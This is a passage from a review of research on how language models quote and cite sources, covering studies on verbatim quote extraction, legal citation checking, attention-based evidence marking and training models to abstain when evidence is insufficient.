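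The disagreements suggest that DeepSeek was slightly too strict. Both authors agreed with all 30 of its "fully supported" verdicts. Of its 30 "partially supported" verdicts, one author thought four should have been "fully supported" and the other thought five should have been. If the same proportion of Opus 5's partially supported claims were in fact fully supported, its score would rise from 37.1% to between 45% and 47%. This correction is rough because the 30 pairs don't all come from Opus 5.

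Two other judges, GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.3, also placed Opus 5 far below GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini. The exact percentages varied by judge because Grok was stricter with almost every model.

The questions are a bigger limitation. GPT-4o mini wrote each one from a particular passage, so the guidelines should always contain an answer. Two clinical professionals reviewed an earlier set of 135 questions written with the same prompts. One approved them all, and the other approved 130 and suggested rewording the other five. This suggests the questions are reasonable, but doesn't show that they are typical of what clinicians ask. Zhang and colleagues describe the test as close to a best case. A model is more likely to fabricate when the answer is missing, so the 4% rate of possible fabrications could be much too low for ordinary use. The study also doesn't measure whether the answers were medically correct.

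A smaller experiment found a similar gap between how often quotes were exact and how often they supported the answer. In *Show Your Work*, Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 read the abstracts of 200 cancer trials and classify whether each trial admitted patients with localized disease, metastatic disease or both. Depending on the model, 83.3% to 91.2% of the runs produced an exact quote. A judge model found that the quote supported the classification in only 48.0% to 78.8% of the cases with evidence.

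They also ran the task without asking for quotes. Requiring quotes lowered the share of trials that received a classification from 98.3% to 92.8% for Gemini and by about two points for the other models. Among the trials that were classified, GPT-5.2 and Gemini scored slightly higher with the requirement, and Claude scored lower. Keeping only the classifications with supporting quotes improved the scores but left fewer results. In this task, quotes helped more with deciding which answers to trust than with producing better answers.

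### Making a model check the cited page

A model can also check citations that someone else has written. Lawyers often cite a specific page of a court decision, so a citation can name the right case but a page that doesn't support the claim. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested whether models notice citation errors, using real citations from United States court opinions and legal briefs along with altered versions. Some altered citations pointed to a different case. In the hard examples, only the page number was wrong.

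For each hard example, the model received the passage containing the citation and the text of the wrongly cited page, so it only had to judge whether the page supported the passage. The fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

In one hard example, the passage quotes a rule that statements "must be analyzed in context", but the cited page describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and backed its decision with a sentence that does not appear on the page. In about two thirds of the errors it missed, GPT-5 falsely asserted that the page expressly supported the claim. In 92% of the missed examples where the passage contained a quote, the quoted words were not on the page, so a simple text search would have flagged them.

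Verma then revised the prompt to make the models:

- check that any quoted words appear on the page;
- judge whether this page supports the claim, not whether the case is relevant in general;
- avoid stating that the page "expressly states" something unless they can find those words or a close paraphrase.

The new prompt also included an example of a wrong page from the right case. The prompt increased the share of wrong pages caught by 9.7 to 27.8 percentage points in court opinions and by 6.5 to 35.5 points in briefs. GPT-5 also improved by 10.5 points on passages that contained no quotes, so matching quotes doesn't explain all of the gains. But the share of valid citations flagged also rose for every model, by 1.0 to 24.7 points.

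The table gives some of the results for court opinions, with the original prompt first. The last column assumes that one citation in 20 has the wrong page and the rest are valid, and shows how many more valid citations a model would flag for each additional error it caught.

| Model | Wrong pages caught (%) | Valid citations flagged (%) | Added false alarms per added catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5 → 51.5 | 4.1 → 5.1 | 1.3 |
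| GPT-4.1 | 38.4 → 66.2 | 11.2 → 22.7 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 59.8 → 73.2 | 13.1 → 19.5 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2 → 77.9 | 11.9 → 36.4 | 25 |

With w for the share of citations that have the wrong page, ΔR for the rise in errors caught and ΔF for the rise in valid citations flagged, the last column is

(1 − w) · ΔF / (w · ΔR).

Verma concludes that the prompt made models more skeptical but not more selective. That is a little too harsh for court opinions, because for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of errors caught rose by more percentage points than the share of valid citations flagged. But when most citations are valid, even a small rise in the false-alarm rate creates a lot of extra work. A lawyer about to file a brief might willingly read nine pages unnecessarily to catch one more error, while a clerk screening hundreds of briefs might not.

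Some of the apparent mistakes may have been correct judgments, because a few of the "wrong" pages may have supported their claims. Three legal analysts reviewed small samples and agreed with the expected labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs.

Checking a citation is harder when a model has to find the cited decision itself. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and gave models search tools. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8, caught fewer errors (62.8%), but more of its flags were correct (76.1%). GPT-5 caught only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, in part because about a fifth of the decisions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

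Gaps in the sources also led to false alarms. The test included 132 valid citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of court decisions, did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors, while GPT-5 flagged 25% and confirmed many of the others through further searches. Similarly, if a tenant pasted in a lease without its last page, the model might delete a correct statement supported only by that page.

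## Extraction by a separate model, by attention or by software

A prompt can ask for exact, relevant and complete quotes, but the model may fail on any of the three. Some systems therefore take part of the work away from the answering model. A separate model can pick the quotes, a program can find the evidence using the answering model's attention, or software can copy the quotes from the source.

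Copying by software guarantees that a quote is exact, but none of these systems guarantees that the quote is relevant or complete. In one test, the extractor with the best overall score found less than half of the words annotators marked as evidence.

### A small model that picks quotes for another

In *LLMQuoter*, Bezerra and Weigang (2025) trained the 3-billion-parameter model Llama 3.2 3B to select quotes for another model to answer from. They used 15,000 HotpotQA questions, 600 of them for testing. The small model learned to imitate quotes that Gemini Pro 1.5 had produced from the question, the text and the correct answer, but it had to select its own quotes without the answer.

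Training took five minutes on one graphics processor because it adjusted only about 24 million parameters. The paper describes one full pass through the 14,400 training questions, but its listed settings, 60 steps of eight examples, cover only 480 of them. Even so, with GPT-4 as the judge, the small model's recall (the share of Gemini's quotes that it also found) rose from 48.3% to 68.0%. Its precision (the share of its own quotes that matched Gemini's) rose from 43.6% to 71.0%.

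Bezerra and Weigang then asked three models, without extra training, to answer questions from either the full text or quotes alone. GPT-4 judged the answers.

| Answering model | Accuracy with full text (%) | Accuracy with Gemini's quotes (%) | Complete extractions needed to break even (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.4 | 62.2 | 39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.7 | 83.0 | 70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.8 | 88.5 | 86 |

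These gains are large, but the answering models received quotes from Gemini, not from the extractor that Bezerra and Weigang trained. The abstract nevertheless presents the gains as a result of that extractor.

Gemini's quotes also had an unfair advantage, because Gemini had the answer when it chose them. For a question about which city administers Rugao, in China, Gemini's quote stops mid-sentence, immediately after the answer, "Nantong". A model that receives only this quote can answer correctly by repeating the last word.

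Another question asks which film came first, *Finding Dory* or *The Wild Country*. Gemini's quotes date *The Wild Country* to 1970 and *Finding Nemo* to 2003, but don't mention *Finding Dory*. All three models answered correctly from these quotes after answering incorrectly from the full text. They must have either known roughly when *Finding Dory* came out or picked the only film in the question that the quotes mentioned. The trained extractor chose the same two quotes, so it would get a perfect score when compared with Gemini, even though the evidence is incomplete.

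The table's last column gives the break-even point for answering from extracted text, which is accuracy with the full text divided by accuracy with complete evidence. The small model found 68.0% of Gemini's quotes on average, so it can't have found all of them for more than 68% of the questions. By this rough standard, its quotes would help Llama 3.2 1B, make little difference to Llama 3.2 3B, and make GPT-3.5 Turbo less accurate. The true results could be better, since some of Gemini's quotes may have been unnecessary and a model can sometimes answer without complete evidence.

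Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral*, tested the actual output of several compressors, programs that shorten or rewrite passages before another model reads them. They gave every answering model the same compressed text for each question. They tested RECOMP, a compressor trained on HotpotQA, on 500 questions from that dataset with 20 answering models. The model that scored lowest with the original text gained 23.8 percentage points, while the one that scored highest lost 0.2. Weak models have more to gain from a shorter text, as the break-even calculation predicts.

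Two compressors that keep or remove whole sentences did less well. EXIT raised average accuracy by 1.7 points on HotpotQA. On NQ-Open, a set of real search questions, EXIT lowered it by 1.9 points and Provence by 2.3. Panthi and Abdelfattah found that compression corrected some wrong answers and made some right ones wrong, in proportions that differed between models. The effect of adding an extractor is therefore uncertain until someone tests it with the model that will use its quotes.

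### Finding evidence through attention

Liu, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *SELFELICIT*, get the evidence from the answering model without making it write any quotes. Instead, they use the weights that the model's attention gives to earlier tokens. For the tenant's question, the procedure would be:

1. A program gives the model the lease and the question, and has it generate one token of an answer.
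2. For each sentence of the lease, the program averages the attention that the sentence's tokens received at that step. Averaging keeps long sentences from scoring higher just because they have more tokens.
3. It repeats this for every layer in the second half of the model and averages the results, which gives each sentence one score.
4. It selects every sentence that scores at least half as much as the top sentence.
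5. It puts text markers around the selected sentences, leaves the rest of the lease in place, and tells the model that the markers show important evidence. The model then answers from the beginning.

With L for the set of layers, nᵢ for the number of tokens in sentence i, and a(ℓ, t) for the attention that token t receives in layer ℓ, the score is

eᵢ = (1 / |L|) Σ (layers ℓ in L) (1 / nᵢ) Σ (tokens t in sentence i) a(ℓ, t),

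and the program selects sentence i if

eᵢ ≥ α · max(e), with α = 0.5.

If clause 14 scored 0.008, clause 22 scored 0.005 and a clause about pets scored 0.001, the program would mark clauses 14 and 22. With a higher α, it marks fewer sentences. Values near 0.5 worked best for questions that needed several facts, while marking only the highest-scoring sentence worked best for simpler search questions.

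The top sentence always passes this test, so the program marks something even when the lease has no clause on notice. The markers then imply that relevant evidence exists, as the opening sentence for Claude 2.1 does. The prompt lets the model reply that it can't answer from the context, but the experiments didn't measure how well it handled questions the context doesn't answer.

Liu and colleagues tested six open-weight models on HotpotQA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. They also tested prompted extraction, in which the model copied out the supporting sentences and a program then marked them in the text. The table shows exact-match scores averaged over the four tests, and how much longer each method took than direct answering.

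| Model | Direct answer | Prompted extraction | Attention | Extra time, prompted | Extra time, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 66.7 | 69.7 | 645% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.0 | 69.4 | 72.6 | 468% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.8 | 69.1 | 71.2 | 248% | −20% |
| Mistral 12B | 59.7 | 62.6 | 64.1 | 416% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.8 | 64.9 | 68.0 | 374% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.4 | 68.3 | 72.0 | 450% | 6% |

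Attention-based marking raised these averages by 1.4 to 5.8 points for every model. Prompted extraction helped three models and slightly hurt the other three. It was also much slower, because the models had to write out the evidence. Llama 3.1 8B generated about 85 tokens per question with prompted extraction and about 9 with either of the other methods.

The paper reports that attention produced a gain of 5.0% to 11.7% and beat prompted extraction in 40 of 48 comparisons. Half of those comparisons use F1, which penalizes extra words, so a shorter reply can score higher without being more accurate. Mistral 7B's average F1 rose by 13 points while its replies became about a third shorter. Many of the exact-match scores are higher than the corresponding F1 scores, which is impossible under strict matching, so a reply probably counted as a match if it contained the reference answer.

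Prompted extraction was also at a disadvantage because the program marked a sentence only if the model had copied it word for word, so a small copying error could leave a sentence unmarked. The model then answered from the marked text without seeing its list of quotes. The comparison therefore shows that attention was a better way to choose sentences for marking, but not that it is better than a prompt that has the model quote and then answer in the same reply.

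### Attention to evidence when the answer is wrong

In their deeper layers, the models gave far more attention to evidence sentences than to other text, even when they answered incorrectly. On HotpotQA, evidence sentences had higher attention scores than other sentences in 85% to 91% of pairs, depending on the model family.

One question was which team Lars Lunde played for when it lost the 1987 European Cup Final. According to the text, he came on as a substitute when Bayern lost the final to FC Porto. The model first answered "FC Porto", then "Bayern Munich" after the program had marked the evidence. Both teams appear in the same sentence, so the first answer looks like a misreading of the right passage.

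A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model missed the relevant passage. In the lease example, the model could attend strongly to clause 14 and still answer "30 days". This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that evidence can influence a model too weakly to determine its answer. The finding also suggests that an extraction prompt may sometimes help by emphasizing a passage the model has already found.

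The paper's subtitle exaggerates when it says that a language model "secretly knows" where the evidence is. A token's effect on the answer depends on its attention weight, the information it carries and what later layers do with that information. High attention to clause 14 can't show that the answer came from clause 14, because the same pattern appears when the answer contradicts the clause. A system that used attention scores as citations could therefore cite a clause that the answer contradicts.

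It is also unclear how much of the gain came from marking the right sentences. On HotpotQA, Liu and colleagues chose sentences using the first quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's layers, which ranked evidence correctly only 59% of the time, not far above chance. The exact-match score was 61.9, compared with 64.9 when they used the second half of the layers. Better selection therefore added only three points, whereas the gain in the main experiment on the same dataset was almost ten. The two experiments gave different scores for the same method, so they evidently used different samples. Marking the entire text added less than two points, so the instruction alone can't explain the gain either.

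Irrelevant documents remained a problem. Accuracy fell with and without the markers when the HotpotQA texts were about 15 times as long. The program usually marked less than a tenth of the longer texts, but the paper has an unfilled placeholder where it should give the share of marked text that came from irrelevant documents. The method also requires access to the model's attention scores, so users of proprietary models such as Claude or GPT can't apply it.

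### Quotes that software copies from the source

Yeung's *Deterministic Quoting* describes a way to guarantee exact quotes even from a model that copies badly. He developed it with colleagues at Invetech, which designs medical devices. A program splits the documents into short sections and gives each a unique reference, which the model must include whenever it quotes that section. After the model replies, the program uses the reference to look up the original section and replaces the model's quote with it. If the reference doesn't exist, the program treats the quote as invalid. The user sees the inserted text in a blue box, separate from the model's own prose.

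The guarantee is most useful with models that make copying errors. In Zhang and colleagues' medical test, about 31% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotes were inexact, while all of Claude Opus 5's were already exact.

Replacing a quote with the source text can also expose an error in the answer. Suppose the tenant's model misquotes clause 14, writing "30 days" instead of "60 days", and repeats the wrong figure in its answer. The program restores the true clause, so the tenant sees "60 days" in the box and "30 days" in the answer beside it. But the program doesn't correct the answer, and a tenant who reads only the answer would still give too little notice.

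Yeung reports a preliminary test with 60 examples, which he did not publish. The design prevents quotes in the blue boxes from being altered, and none were. The rate of hallucinations outside the boxes fell from 12% to 2%, or from about seven examples to one. The share of relevant quotes rose from 90% to 92%, a difference of about one example, and the share of questions answered rose from 83% to 88%, a difference of about three. The new prompt also told the model to answer from the reference material and cite it for every claim, so the prompt may have contributed as much as the copying to the drop in hallucinations.

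The program displays only whole sections, so the model can't cut a qualification out of a clause, but it can still choose the wrong clause. Willison (2024), in a short blog post titled *Deterministic Quoting*, called the technique a useful improvement but warned that a model could still pick misleading quotes or hallucinate details in the accompanying text. Yeung acknowledges both limits.

### The ACL-Verbatim benchmark

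*ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) goes further by answering questions about computational linguistics papers with passages from those papers and no prose written by a model. One of its extractors is a small model, with 150 million parameters, that labels each token of a passage as evidence or not evidence. Software then copies the stretches labelled as evidence, so the extractor writes no text and can't alter a quote.

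To test how well extractors choose evidence, the researchers generated 20 search queries and retrieved five passages for each, giving 100 query-passage pairs. They judged 47 of the passages relevant and marked 78 stretches of evidence in them. The other 53 contained nothing worth extracting.

The table compares the words each extractor selected with the words the researchers had marked, so precision and recall are measured per word, not per quote. The "paragraph" prompt asked for complete supporting passages, including the sentences that introduce or interpret the evidence.

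| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small labelling model | 65.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 |
| GLM-5 | 44.5 | 53.8 | 48.7 |
| Mistral Small, default prompt | 40.4 | 56.0 | 46.9 |
| Mistral Small, paragraph prompt | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, default prompt | 44.7 | 40.9 | 42.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, paragraph prompt | 39.4 | 57.4 | 46.7 |
| Provence | 27.6 | 45.7 | 34.4 |
| Zilliz Semantic Highlight | 47.0 | 22.1 | 30.1 |

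The small model scored highest, although it had learned from about 21,000 examples labelled by Qwen 3.6 35B, which scored lower. Its lead is uncertain because the test has only 20 queries and the researchers, who marked the evidence themselves, could not properly measure how well annotators agreed. They also chose the small model's cut-off for labelling a token as evidence by comparing scores on the same test. With the least favourable cut-off they tried, its F1 was 49.3, barely above GLM-5's.

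Changing the prompt mostly replaced missed evidence with irrelevant selections. With the paragraph prompt, Mistral Small's recall rose by 17 points, but its precision fell and its F1 hardly changed. Qwen's recall also rose and its precision fell, but it improved by four points overall.

The small model selected nothing from 60 of the 100 passages, but only 53 were irrelevant, so it missed at least seven relevant ones completely. It fully covered only 28 of the 78 marked stretches. Mistral Small with the paragraph prompt selected nothing from 35 passages, so it extracted text from at least 18 irrelevant ones. A clerk checking leases would probably prefer Mistral's extra text to the small model's omissions, because an irrelevant clause is easier to spot than a missing one. Recski and colleagues, however, prefer high precision because their system is meant to filter out irrelevant search results.

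One query was for the number of downsampled training examples in hate speech detection research. Downsampling means discarding some examples, usually to balance a dataset. A retrieved passage contained detailed statistics about a hate speech dataset but nothing about downsampling. The small model correctly selected nothing, while four other extractors selected text about the size of the dataset or the merging of labels. A hurried reader could mistake one of those figures for the answer.

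### What exact copying cannot rule out

The full title of the *ACL-Verbatim* paper includes the phrase "hallucination-free question answering", which is accurate only if hallucination means invented text. In the notation used earlier, copying by software sets p(e | c, q) to zero for any quote e that doesn't appear in the context c. It doesn't affect how the remaining probability is divided among passages that do appear. For a lease with 200 sentences, all 2²⁰⁰ possible selections of sentences, including the empty one, are verbatim.

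Many of those selections would mislead the tenant. A clause about pets would be irrelevant but harmless. The clause that sets the landlord's notice period would look like an answer but give the wrong figure. Clause 14 without clause 22 would be relevant but incomplete for a tenant whose job is moving elsewhere.

An exact quote can reverse the meaning of its source. If a lease reads "No tenant may keep pets", the words "tenant may keep pets" are a verbatim quote. Copying whole sentences or clauses prevents this error but gives the reader more text. The quote can still leave out an exception in another clause.

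Exact copying still has a clear advantage over rewriting, because a reader can trace the quote to its source. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) compared systems that select sentences with systems that summarize them. Qwen2.5-7B answered 944 ambiguous factual questions from the shortened text and cited it. An automatic evaluator checked how many citations supported the answer.

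When RECOMP summarized the documents, 86% of the citations were supported by the summaries but only 12% by the original sentences. A summary can therefore make an answer look well supported when the source does not support it, or when nobody can find the support. When sentences were selected verbatim, the figure was 49% by either standard, because the model saw the source text itself.

The 12% may be too low because Mody had the evaluator trace each summary to a single supporting sentence, so a summary that correctly combined two sentences could fail. The same evaluator both traced the sources and scored the citations, and nobody checked its judgments against human ones.

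Even so, 49% is poor for exact quotes and close to the 51% that the model achieved with the full documents. Selecting sentences preserved the link to the source but did not improve the support. A system that shows only quotes makes no unsupported claims of its own, but it leaves readers to draw the conclusion. If it adds a written answer, a person or program still has to check whether the quotes support it.

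### Training a model to cite evidence or abstain

Training can teach the answering model to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies. A reply earned 0.5 points for the right format and one more point for correctly choosing between quoting evidence and flagging that the evidence was insufficient. When the evidence was sufficient, the reply could earn further points for matching the reference evidence and answer. On questions about scientific papers, Qwen3-4B flagged missing evidence 42.2% of the time when prompted with three solved examples and 74.9% after training, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 78.8% to 74.3%. On HotpotQA, its rate of flagging missing evidence rose from 60.8% to 66.2% and its accuracy on answerable questions from 89.5% to 91.6%. Llama 3.1 8B's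 accuracy on answerable HotpotQA questions rose from 27.4% to 88.9% after training, but its success at flagging missing evidence fell from 89.2% to 44.6%. SuRe, a more elaborate prompting method that assumes the evidence is sufficient, cut DeepSeek's rate of flagging missing evidence on HotpotQA from 76.0% to 1.0%. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded Qwen only for exact matches with the reference evidence and answer, it answered HotpotQA questions about as accurately as before, but its quotes scored 22 out of 100 for overlap with the reference evidence, compared with 70 under the standard reward. The training results come from single runs on small models. The trained models may also add an answer from their own knowledge after flagging insufficient evidence, so the tenant could still read "30 days", though with a warning that the lease doesn't support it.
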